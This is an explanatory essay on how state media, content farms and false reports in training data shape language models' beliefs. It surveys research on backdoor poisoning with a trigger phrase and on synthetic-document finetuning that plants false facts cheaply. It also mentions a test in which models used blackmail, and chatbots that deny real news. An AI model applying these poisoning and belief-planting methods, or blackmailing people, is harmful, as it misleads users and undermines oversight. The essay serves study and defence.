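A matching document does not have to come from a state outlet. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA that recirculation involves "the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages". Rewritten content-farm articles spread a claim in a similar way, but a five-word match would miss many of them.

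Waight and colleagues next checked whether commercial models had learned this material. When given the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, the models supplied the expected second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from ordinary Chinese web text. This is about the most direct evidence that researchers outside the companies can get. It shows that the models had trained on the phrases, though possibly on pages that quoted them to criticise them.

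The researchers ran an experiment to test whether state media changed the opinions in a model's answers, since completing a phrase doesn't show this. They continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese text. The study's online supplement, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, describes three separate collections: articles scripted by the state, other articles from state-controlled media, and ordinary web pages from CulturaX. The researchers then asked the retrained models and the original about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and recorded which answer was more favourable to the government.

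With the scripted articles, answers were warmer nearly 80% of the time after 6,400 documents, compared with about 50% if the training had had no effect. This figure doesn't measure how much warmer the answers were, so a slight change of tone in most of them could produce the same 80% as a drastic one.

All three collections, including the ordinary web pages, made the answers more favourable. Some of the shift therefore came from more training on Chinese text, part of which is recycled state media. The scripted articles had the strongest effect, and the gap between them and the other two collections is better evidence of their influence than the 80% alone.

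The articles were also the last thing the model trained on before the researchers tested it. In real pretraining, they would appear among billions of other pages, and the model would have time to forget part of what it learned from them. The experiment therefore shows that a fairly small number of articles can change a model, but not that 6,400 articles anywhere in a large corpus would do so.

The effect also spread to other languages. It was largest in those whose writing systems overlap with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share some of its tokens.

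Outsiders can't retrain commercial models, so Waight and colleagues compared the same models' answers in Chinese and in English. Nine people, working blind, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Audits judged by a language model showed the same pattern, both with the researchers' own questions and with questions from real users. The gap was bigger in larger models, and it also appeared for Russia and North Korea.

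Finally, they looked at 37 countries where one language is dominant. In countries with less media freedom, models gave answers that were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest media, there was little difference, and in a few cases the national-language answers were slightly less favourable.

The comparisons of languages and countries are weaker evidence than the Llama experiment because they could have other explanations, such as people in countries with controlled media censoring what they write online, which a model would also learn from. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the 37-country result is a correlation, and they studied China in detail partly for that reason. The findings are much more convincing together than any one is alone. State text is in an open corpus, commercial models can complete its phrases, training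 on it changes an open model, and commercial models differ between languages in the expected direction.

### A warmer tone and a false event

None of this shows that state media gave a model false beliefs about what happened. Suppose someone asks two models how a government handled a flood. One answers that help arrived late and 300 people died, and the other answers that the army rescued thousands. A judge would call the second answer more favourable to the government, but both could be true. To find out whether the second model holds a false belief, a researcher would have to ask it how many people died and compare its answer with the real number.

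Waight and colleagues' results therefore apply most directly to the slant of content-farm writing, such as the recurring hostility to the West in some AI-generated commentary.

Slant and false belief are not always separate. If a model stops mentioning the 300 deaths, users will be misinformed even though every sentence they read was true. State media can do a lot of damage through emphasis and omission. A false report of a destroyed port is different because someone has to accept a specific claim that other pages contradict, and it may be harder to get a model to accept such a claim than to change its tone.

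### Overwriting a fact the model already knows

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts that gave either a true or a false version of simple facts, such as whether hockey players hit a puck or a ball and whether the First World War ended in 1918 or 1922. The texts imitated news, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic writing. The researchers varied the share of texts that gave the false version.

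| Share of texts with the false version | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for any false share of half or more, but the detailed results give that figure for false shares of 90% and above. Between a quarter and a third of answers usually matched neither version. At an even split, the true answer was therefore probably still somewhat more common than the false one.

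The models often kept giving the right answer through long stretches of training and then switched to the false one within a short period. When all the texts were false, a visible change came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 steps. A developer could therefore test a model early in an update, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a model that holds a false belief.

Churina and colleagues also examined which answer each layer of the models favoured. When half or more of the texts were false, the true answer usually stayed ahead through most of the network and fell behind only in the last layers. The false answers appeared under several phrasings of the question, which is some evidence that the models had formed a belief and not just memorised a sentence. The false answers carried over less strongly to other languages. When asked in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers, but they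 gave unclear answers more often than the false one.

The training also made the models much worse at commonsense reasoning, and when the researchers asked late versions of the models to justify a false answer, they tended to produce repetitive loops or fragments. Training on the true versions caused only a slight decline, so the false content seems to be responsible. Still, some of the results at 90% and 100% come from a model that had partly broken down, which a developer would probably notice before releasing it.

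The port story, with a false share of 75%, falls between two of the shares that Churina and colleagues tested. If their trivia results applied to this story, the model would give the false version between about a third and 60% of the time. There are good reasons to expect either a higher or a lower rate.

The training texts in *Layer of Truth* covered only the chosen facts, so the models trained on each claim repeatedly, with little time to forget it. A real corpus would dilute the port story enormously. On the other hand, the models had already learned from many ordinary pages that hockey players hit a puck. A model has learned nothing about a strike that happened last month, so a false report about it has less earlier training to override.

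The results don't clearly support that second argument, though it is reasonable. Concrete, common facts shifted most, while specialised facts and facts tied to a particular time shifted less. The experiment covered only 52 items, too few to say why. The largest model tested had seven billion parameters, and a frontier model might respond differently.

### What the 250 poisoned documents showed

The figure of 250 documents, said to be enough to poison a language model of any size, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on ordinary text plus a few poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then a string of random tokens.

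With 250 of these documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger phrase and wrote normally when it didn't. Training on more clean text made no real difference. The largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much of it as the smallest, and the poisoned documents were only about 0.00016% of its training tokens.

This suggests that even a tiny share of a huge corpus can matter, but it doesn't follow that 250 articles could make a model believe a port was destroyed.

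The trigger phrase appeared almost nowhere except in the poisoned documents, so practically every page that contained it trained the model to give the same response. A real strike has other coverage, so the influence of 250 false articles could depend on how many accurate ones there are. They would make up 83% of the coverage if there were 50 accurate articles, but less than 5% for a major strike with 5,000.

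Souly and colleagues also trained their models to do something much simpler than hold a belief, which was to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. They didn't test whether a claim survives rewording, further reasoning or a challenge, as a belief should. The gibberish also appears only when someone types the phrase, while a false belief about a war could affect anyone who asks about it.

The experiment is most relevant to an event that a content farm has made up and nobody else has written about, because no page contradicts the poisoned ones, as was the case with the trigger. A few hundred rewritten articles might be enough for a large model to learn the story, but we can't infer the number from the gibberish result, because printing random tokens after a code phrase doesn't involve any claim about the world.

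## Whether training preserves the source, the hedge and the warning

False reports about wars often carry some sign of doubt. A post says that a cleric has "reportedly" died, an article cites an unnamed channel for its report of a strike, or a video is labeled as AI-generated. A model that trains on the sentence "an unnamed channel says the port was destroyed" could learn that the port was destroyed, or only that a channel said so. In experiments with plausible claims, models mostly learned the claim but not the warning attached to it. But the training in those experiments was far more concentrated than training on a real corpus.

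The training objective allows a model either to keep a claim tied to its source or to learn the claim without the source. Training on the sentence "an unnamed channel says the port was destroyed" lowers the loss by raising the probability of "destroyed" after "an unnamed channel says the port was". An ideal learner could do this without changing the probability of "destroyed" after "the port was" in a text that names no source. But the same weights produce both probabilities, and both openings end in the same three words, so an update that raises the first will probably raise the second too. The size of the second increase can only be measured by experiment.

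### Planting false facts in a large model

Slocum and colleagues tested in detail what a model believes after such training. Their method, synthetic document finetuning, starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then writes news articles, academic papers, textbook pages and other documents set in that world, and revises each one. For each of 24 false claims, grouped into four levels of plausibility, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

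| Grade | Example | Could a strict probe tell the planted claims from true ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not for three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly yes |
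| Absurd claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly yes |

Training the model on invented recent events worked on almost every test. The model used the claims when it wrote code or estimated quantities. Telling it "You were just finetuned on something false" and asking it to reason from first principles lowered its belief only slightly. It seldom found the error in a text that repeated the claim, and in debates it often defended the claim with details from the invented account. The effect also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the documents were in English. But in *Layer of Truth*, false trivia carried over poorly to Russian, perhaps because the models were at most a tenth of the size.

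Training instilled absurd claims less consistently. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the model recognised the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text.

The results for events after the cutoff are hard to interpret because the original model, with no extra training, already gave the false version often. Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy events that tended to be surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false version was usually that the event had not happened. A model with no information about a surprising event will tend to say the same. Content farms tend instead to report dramatic events that never took place, and those claims may be harder to instill through training. The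 claims about events before the cutoff are a better guide to the effect of such reports because they include altered outcomes, such as the result of a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas.

Refusals also complicate the comparison, because the reported scores leave them out. On open questions about events after the cutoff, the original model declined to answer about 50% of the time and the trained model about 20%. If, for example, the original model answered 50 of 100 questions and gave the false version in 35, while the trained model answered 80 and gave it in 76, the scores would be 70% and 95%. But someone who asked all 100 questions would get the false version 35 times from the original model and 76 times from the trained one. Part of the harm is that training made the model answer questions it would previously have declined.

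The strict probe in the table is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, trained the classifier to separate falsehoods from truths on some topics, and tested it on another. The classifier failed on every invented event after the cutoff. Even where it succeeds, the model may still believe the claim, because the classifier could be detecting a quirk of the generated documents.

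### Quantity, variety and authority

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and absurd claims needed more. That is a lot of text for one rumour, but it is cheap to generate. Producing 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with another. For plausible claims, repeated training on a smaller set worked about as well as training on a larger one.

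In another test, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how varied they were. Paraphrases of a single account were enough to make the model give the false answer to a direct question, but it used the claim much more in estimates and other indirect reasoning when the documents came from many different prompts. Thirty rewrites of one article about a strike are like the paraphrases, so they might teach a model to say that the port lies in ruins without teaching it to leave the port out of an export estimate. A rumour that sets off varied commentary, as the false report of Ayatollah Arafi's death did, would probably affect the model's indirect reasoning more.

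The model's belief in a claim did not change when the researchers rewrote the documents to feature famous and credible people and institutions, invented but believable ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear. Belief rose most when the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with each other, while realism mattered little. A network that repeats one script across many channels produces text that is both direct and consistent.

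### Warnings at the top of the page

The most direct test of a warning comes from Slocum and colleagues, who put one at the top of every planted document. One version described the text as "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also identified the false parts, and another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened the models' belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones.

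When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model either doesn't use this ability during training or absorbs the content in spite of it. A plausible reason is that the training loss pushes the model to predict every token in a document, including the 500 or so that assert the claim after one line of warning.

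The researchers found one way to prevent the belief. They trained the model on conversations whose instructions called the account false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer treated the account as true, perhaps because it had learned to do so only when told to pretend. The same instructions at the top of an ordinary document weakened the belief but did not reliably prevent it, and news pages rarely include anything like them.

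These results apply better to some real pages than others. A script that flatly describes a strike under an "AI-generated" label is very similar to the documents in the experiment. Hot Air's article on Arafi, which put a warning under a headline that treated his death as fact, is fairly similar. The Deccan Chronicle's report kept the hedge beside the claim. Fewer of its words state the claim flatly, so *p*(flat) should rise less, but the experiment didn't test this because its warning was at the top of the document.

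If a model can learn a claim from a document labelled as false in a disclaimer, it may also learn a rumour from an article that debunks it. This makes the worst case for corrections, in which a quoted rumour affects the model as much as a plain statement, more credible. However, fact-checks normally also give the true account, and spend more than a line on it.

### The same claim in a prompt

Models handle a claim differently when they read it in a prompt than when they learn it in training. Sutradhar and Roger compared the two in Qwen3-8B, the model that almost always named the prompt as its source when it accepted a false fact given there. For each of 25 false facts, they trained a separate copy of the model on 10,000 documents about it. These copies used the facts as their own knowledge and held on to them better than any prompted model when a user objected twice.

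The researchers also used a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often when the original model processed a false claim from its prompt than when a trained copy processed the false claim it had learned. The original model therefore seems to answer as if a prompted claim were true while still representing it internally as false.

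Sutradhar and Roger then tried to build a single model that would believe anything placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many different facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the slot. On simple questions about new facts, the model acted as if it believed them 9% of the time without this training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. In training, the text after the slot always agreed with the fact in it, so the slot works like a source that has never been wrong.

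Events after the cutoff remained difficult because the model had no information about them and tended to accept the prompt's account. Slocum and colleagues found such events among the easiest to plant through training, again because nothing in the weights contradicted them. A model given a false report of last week's strike in its prompt may well name the source, but a later model trained on enough copies of that report may present its claims as common knowledge.

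### Learning whom to trust

If a model can learn to rely on a slot, it might also learn to rely on good sources and discount bad ones. Two teams tested this in 2023. One team published the final version of its paper in 2024 as *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues).

The researchers gave 4,000 famous people random names, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". The model trained on definitions stating whom some of the names stood for, and on questions and answers about the renamed people. Each definition began with one of two random strings that served as source labels. The answers always agreed with definitions that had the reliable label and never with those that had the unreliable one. In a second round, the model trained only on new definitions, without any questions and answers about the people they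 named. Afterwards it answered questions about the new names better if their definitions had carried the reliable label.

The gap was small on ordinary questions and wider when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly who a name stood for. It grew as the labels became more consistent and vanished when they were right half the time. When the labels were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions from the usually reliable source more than right ones from the usually unreliable source. A model could absorb a respected newspaper's rare mistakes in the same way.

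A classifier given the model's activations could not identify which label had introduced a name. The label seems to have changed how much the model learned from a sentence, without the model storing who said it. So a model that has learned to give more weight to good sources may still be unable to identify the source of a particular claim.

When the label came at the end of the sentence, where news writers often put the source, the effect disappeared on the direct question and weakened on the others. A language model processes text from left to right, so it has already predicted the claim by the time it reaches "a channel said".

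*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, disagreed about what each of 60 fictitious chatbots did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained statements that named no outlet and agreed with one of the two. The researchers varied how often these statements agreed with TechNews, trained GPT-3 on the text, and then asked the model about the remaining 20 chatbots.

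The incentive to keep track of the outlets is easy to calculate. If TechNews is right in a share *p* of cases, a model that knows this can reduce its average loss on the choice between the two versions to

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

A model that ignores the outlets can't do better than log 2, or about 0.69, on a chatbot it hasn't seen confirmed.

| How often TechNews was right | Lowest average loss, *H*(*p*) | Answers that matched TechNews |
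|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.56 | 92% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 60% |

When TechNews was reliable 50% of the time, tracking the outlets gained nothing, and GPT-3 showed little preference between them. At 75%, the gain was modest, but GPT-3 gave TechNews's description nine times in ten. This test measured only recall of a description, and when Berglund and colleagues tried to get the model to act on the more reliable outlet's description, the early results were inconclusive.

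Both experiments seem to conflict with the finding that famous institutions made planted documents no more convincing. The rest of the training text probably explains the difference. The 40,000 planted documents all agreed, and nothing in them showed that one institution was right more often than another. Llama could have learned to trust famous institutions during its original training. The result gives no sign that it did, but with so many documents in agreement, a more credible source may have made little difference.

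### A content farm's record

A model can learn to give less weight to a content farm's claims only if something in the text consistently identifies the farm and other pages show how often it is wrong. Most farms probably meet neither condition.

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in models, points out that ordinary pretraining leaves out the web address, so models must tell sources apart mainly by superficial differences in style. Content farms imitate the style of news, share material and keep appearing under new names. An established agency is much easier to recognise because its name appears in thousands of articles, but a farm can put that name in its own articles too.

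A farm's record also looks better in a corpus than it is. Suppose a farm publishes 100 stories, 80 rewritten from real news and 20 invented. Other pages confirm all 80 true stories, since the farm took them from those pages. Hardly anyone writes about an invented strike on a minor target, so perhaps two of the 20 inventions get a rebuttal. Of the 82 stories that other pages confirm or rebut, 80 are true, so the farm appears 98% accurate when it is 80% accurate. Mixing real and invented news could therefore lead a model to treat the farm as reliable, much as DFRLab thinks it leads viewers to trust the farm.

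A new content farm has no track record, and models may not discount text from unknown sources. In the second round of training, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included a third label that the model had never seen. On the direct question, the model learned more from definitions with this new label than from those with the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the result reversed when they merged the two rounds.

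### Putting labels on training text

A developer could supply the missing identification by putting each page's address before its text during pretraining. This seems to help training generally. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with page addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Detailed quality scores also sped up training, but coarse labels did not, and combining addresses with quality scores gave no further benefit.

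*MAPLE* (2026) tested labels on news text and found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping them. The correct answers to its questions varied by place, and the web address probably helped because it often reveals the country and the outlet. The study looked only at geography, but the same design could test whether a model learns to separate an outlet's claims from established facts.

Labels can also help a model identify the source of an answer. *DebugLM* (2026) trained models to produce a source tag with each answer, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model identified the right dataset 96% of the time on average. A separate small classifier that only had to sort the finished answers was right 98% of the time. The datasets covered very different material, such as medical conversations and facts about invented authors, so an answer's subject often revealed its source. Distinguishing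 a newspaper's report of a strike from a content farm's rewrite would be much harder.

Labelling pages with their addresses won't by itself make a model sceptical, because the model still needs evidence about which addresses publish false stories. A developer could provide that by labelling pages with a reliability rating instead. But users' questions arrive without a label, so the developer would also have to train the model to answer as if continuing a reliable page, or claims from unreliable pages could still appear in its answers. Schuster, Gautam and Markert found in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) that source labels can also influence a model when it reads pages at answer time, although repetition can override them.

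### From finetuning to ordinary pretraining

In the experiments with Llama, half of the training documents were about the planted claim, whereas in the port example a false page turns up only about once every 6,500 steps. The threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is therefore a poor guide to how many pages it takes to plant a claim in pretraining. Greater capability is unlikely to protect newer models, however. Slocum and colleagues tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones believed the planted claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones.

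Slocum and colleagues also trained a finished chatbot, whereas web pages normally enter a model before post-training. To examine how much that matters, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, planted five false claims in Qwen3-14B in two ways. They either trained the finished model directly or trained the base model and added the resulting change in its weights to the finished one. On a scale of 0 to 100, belief in the claims rose from 10 to 93 with direct training and to 82 with the transferred change. Direct training also lowered the model's general-ability score from 79 to 64, while the transferred change left it at 78. The false beliefs therefore don't depend on the damage that finetuning does to a finished model.

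The damage includes what Nutter and colleagues call reality drift, in which a model starts to treat unrelated fictional things as real. After direct training on documents about invented AI behaviour, Qwen gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The researchers also trained a base model on a mixture of such documents and ordinary web text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. This model showed very little reality drift, but it still gave the invented companies and products in the documents a 94–95% chance of being real, compared with 53% for a model that had not seen the documents. A false story can evidently survive some post-training, although commercial developers do far more of it.

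Post-training can also weaken what a model learned earlier. Nutter and colleagues examined a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on documents about good conduct. Before post-training, it never used blackmail in a test scenario, while a comparison model did so 19% of the time. After the first stage of post-training, the rates were 31.5% for the model trained on those documents and 37% for the comparison model, so most of the difference had disappeared. Factual beliefs may not weaken in the same way, because post-training targets conduct much more directly than beliefs about events such as the fate of a port.

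The biggest difference between these experiments and a real corpus is the lack of contrary documents. The planted claims about older events contradicted what Llama had learned before, but the new training included no accurate reports alongside them. Krestnikov's results with small models show how much conflicting text can matter. When every solution in the training text was correct, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 99.7% of the probability. When each correct solution was accompanied by a wrong one produced by a fixed rule, that fell to between 51% and 56%. Accurate reports should similarly weaken a model's belief in a false story about a strike. Training a fairly small model from scratch on the same mixture of reports, with and without "reportedly" on the false ones, could test whether the hedge weakens that belief further.

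## What models recall about recent wars and other recent events

How much false text a model learns about a war also depends on when its training text ends. The first pages about an attack are whatever people can publish fastest, and corrections come later. Suppose a false report of a strike produces 90 pages in two days, and accurate accounts then appear at a rate of ten a week. If the crawl stops *t* weeks after the strike, the false share of the coverage is

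$$\frac{90}{90 + 10t}$$

That is 90% after one week, 50% after nine weeks and 25% after 27 weeks. A crawl that ended on 3 March 2026 would probably contain many more copies of the rumour that Ayatollah Arafi had died than fact-checks of it.

Important wars also get years of further coverage, such as histories, reports on court cases and anniversary articles. Events from the last few months before a model's cutoff have only initial coverage, and often not much of it.

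### A model has more than one cutoff

Developers usually give a single date for a model's knowledge cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed that a model's "effective cutoff", the date that its knowledge of a source best matches, can be years earlier than that. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely tokens. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

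The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matched Wikipedia as of mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in that data were versions from before 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced this to the many old pages in new web crawls and to deduplication that misses slightly different copies, some of which differ only in spacing or footnote numbers. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded all pages on Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but the model still learned Wikipedia text from copies elsewhere, and its effective cutoff for that text was around January 2020.

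This matters for any page that people correct during a war. If an article says in March that 300 people died in a battle, and editors lower the figure to 80 in June, a July crawl may contain the June version once and the March version on several other sites. However, the experiment used old models, and it measured their familiarity with wording, not how they would answer questions about a battle.

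*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how well models answer questions about news from 2021 to 2025. The researchers grouped about 80,000 news items from that period into stories and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions. They kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The language model that drafted the questions also graded the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical program looked for dates at which the scores suddenly dropped.

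Some models had one clear drop in score and others had several. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Anthropic gives its cutoff as January 2025, which fits the second drop but does not reflect the first. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main pretraining data ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic added less text about later events.

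However, at least eleven models from nine companies had their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting most of their data in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the companies may have shared a source of text that began to supply less. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-4's scores stayed high until late 2024. The early drops are therefore weak evidence about how any one company trained its model. The later drops are much better evidence of where each model's knowledge ends, because they differ between models.

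Developers have begun to acknowledge the problem. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), Anthropic gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a training cutoff of January 2026 and a "reliable" cutoff of August 2025. The training data may include some text about a war that began in the five months between those dates, but perhaps not enough for the model to be reliable about it.

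Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't help much. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, but its scores didn't drop until the test reached material from September 2023, and OpenAI itself puts the cutoff in mid-2024.

### Guessing with search switched off

Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. Some models followed this instruction much better than others.

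| Model | Score before first drop (out of 2) | Score after last drop | Questions declined after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.11 | 0.13 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 | 0.19 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.36 | 0.14 | 13% |

For every 100 questions about events after its last drop, GPT-OSS-120B gave 68 answers and scored 19 points. At least 49 of the 68 answers were completely wrong, even if each point came from a different, partly correct answer. By the same calculation, the small Gemma model gave at least 73 completely wrong answers out of 87. People asking a chatbot about a war don't normally tell it not to speculate, so guessing may be more common in ordinary use.

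How often a model guesses depends heavily on its post-training. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions after their last drop. Training a model to decline this frequently leads it to invent fewer events, but may also stop it from answering questions about things it did learn close to its cutoff.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model remembers an event, either. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests models on recent news with and without internet access. Without access, they answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of the questions correctly, and their scores were 17 to 74.5 percentage points lower than with it. Some of these correct answers came from reasoning about what was likely to happen. A model could similarly guess that a fragile ceasefire had collapsed. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) draws its 400 questions from articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, but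 it can't rule out that earlier text foreshadowed some of the events.

*FutureBench* (2026) tests whether each model knows each item instead of inferring it from the item's date. Its 1,827 older items cover January 2020 to April 2024, before the cutoffs of the five models tested on them. Its 1,802 newer items cover November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of six models. The models got few of the newer items right when given no supporting text.

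These benchmarks probably overstate how well models recall minor war events. The stories behind the *LLMLagBench* questions appeared in about ten outlets on average, and each appeared in at least one large or reliable outlet. A strike on a small port might appear in only two outlets and on thirty content farms. None of the benchmarks focuses on wars, and *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* covers only technology, health, business and entertainment.

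### "Reported but unconfirmed" is not an option

On 2 March 2026, the best answer to "Is Ayatollah Arafi dead?" was that accounts on X had reported his death but nobody had confirmed it. None of these benchmarks' scores distinguish such an answer from a true or false one. Pęzik and colleagues compare every reply with one reference answer and count refusals separately, so they would have no category for a careful description of a disputed report.

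Fact-checking studies come a little closer. *CAAFC* (2026) describes an automated fact-checker that sorts claims into true, false and unverifiable. In a test on 196 recent claims, it correctly identified five of the six unverifiable ones, but it had outside evidence to consult, and six claims are too few to establish much. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) examined what basis GPT-4o mini had for judging 240 false claims about eight events after its cutoff, including the missile exchanges between Iran and Israel. The model had no basis for a verdict on 108 of the claims and only general knowledge to judge another 122.

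"Reported but unconfirmed" describes the evidence and requires the model to say who made the report, whereas having no basis for a verdict is a fact about the model. The correct answer also changes with time. A few days later, calling the Arafi rumour "unconfirmed" would have made it seem more credible than it was. A useful benchmark would therefore need to record what was known on each date and compare the model's answer with the evidence available by its cutoff.

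This kind of test is also biased toward false claims. Of the 196 claims in *CAAFC*, 182 were false and only eight were true, presumably because fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods. A program that called everything false would be right 93% of the time. A developer who tuned a model on such a collection could make it reject surprising news whether or not it is true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) examines a related error, in which models call genuine articles fake because of their genre, although its prompts also allow only the answers "real" or "fake".

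### When models deny real events

Donald Trump announced the capture of Nicolás Maduro on the morning of 3 January 2026, and the White House confirmed it, according to EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*. Hours later, Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and it replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it and attributed such claims to misinformation or "hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events". Claude and Google's chatbot got it right, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

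Wired blamed the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) instead blames the software that controls when ChatGPT searches. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", so it spent less computing power on the answer.

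ChatGPT lacked the news because it didn't run a search, but that doesn't explain why it denied the event. It could have answered that it had no information about Venezuela after September 2024.

Google's Gemini 3 made a more general version of this mistake when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it without internet access in 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model repeatedly rejected the correct year. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, it called them fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It accepted the correct year once it could search.

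Models with access to search can still doubt that recent events happened. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, written by a user of Gemini 3 Pro, quotes the model's reasoning from February 2026. When search results mentioned Trump's second term, the model wrote that this "screams alternate reality or satire", though it nearly always reached a reasonable answer. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model, when editing a nonfiction newsletter about 2025, decided to treat it as "a purely fictional scenario".

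Grok, the chatbot built into X, made a related error during the 2026 war with Iran. According to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, it told users for hours that a genuine picture of destruction at a school was old and that media reports were a hoax.

### Did the news look like speculation?

Models may deny these events because surprising events resemble speculation in their training text. Anything a model has read about a US raid to seize Maduro was written before the raid, so it was a forecast, a threat or fiction. The same is true of nearly everything it has read about dates after its cutoff. A content farm that has predicted the fall of a government every week for years would add many more such forecasts.

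The wording of the denials fits this idea. ChatGPT's answer included the suggestion that people were confusing "rhetoric with actual military action", and Perplexity's mentioned hypothetical scenarios. Gemini's reasoning described real AI models released after its cutoff as "speculative" and treated a question about the events of 2026 as a request for a forecast. But a model's explanation of its answer is also generated text and may not reflect what caused the answer. Marcus calls the reasons ChatGPT gave "complete fabrication".

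A simpler explanation is that the model repeats the last situation it knows about. All of ChatGPT's training text about who governed Venezuela would have named Maduro or disputed his election, and none would have described his capture. Pęzik and colleagues give "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025" as a plausible mistake by a model asked when the boxer died, and a model could make that mistake without having read any speculation about his death. Slocum and colleagues' untrained model likewise often said that surprising events after its cutoff had not happened.

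An anecdote in *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog Howling Infinite, also counts slightly against the speculation theory. ChatGPT kept denying Maduro's capture despite apparently having information about the crisis in Iran. Commentators had speculated about war with Iran for decades, so if speculation were the main cause, ChatGPT would probably have denied that crisis too. When the blogger asked Claude for an explanation, it suggested that ChatGPT had seen different amounts of text about the two events, which is plausible but only a chatbot's guess.

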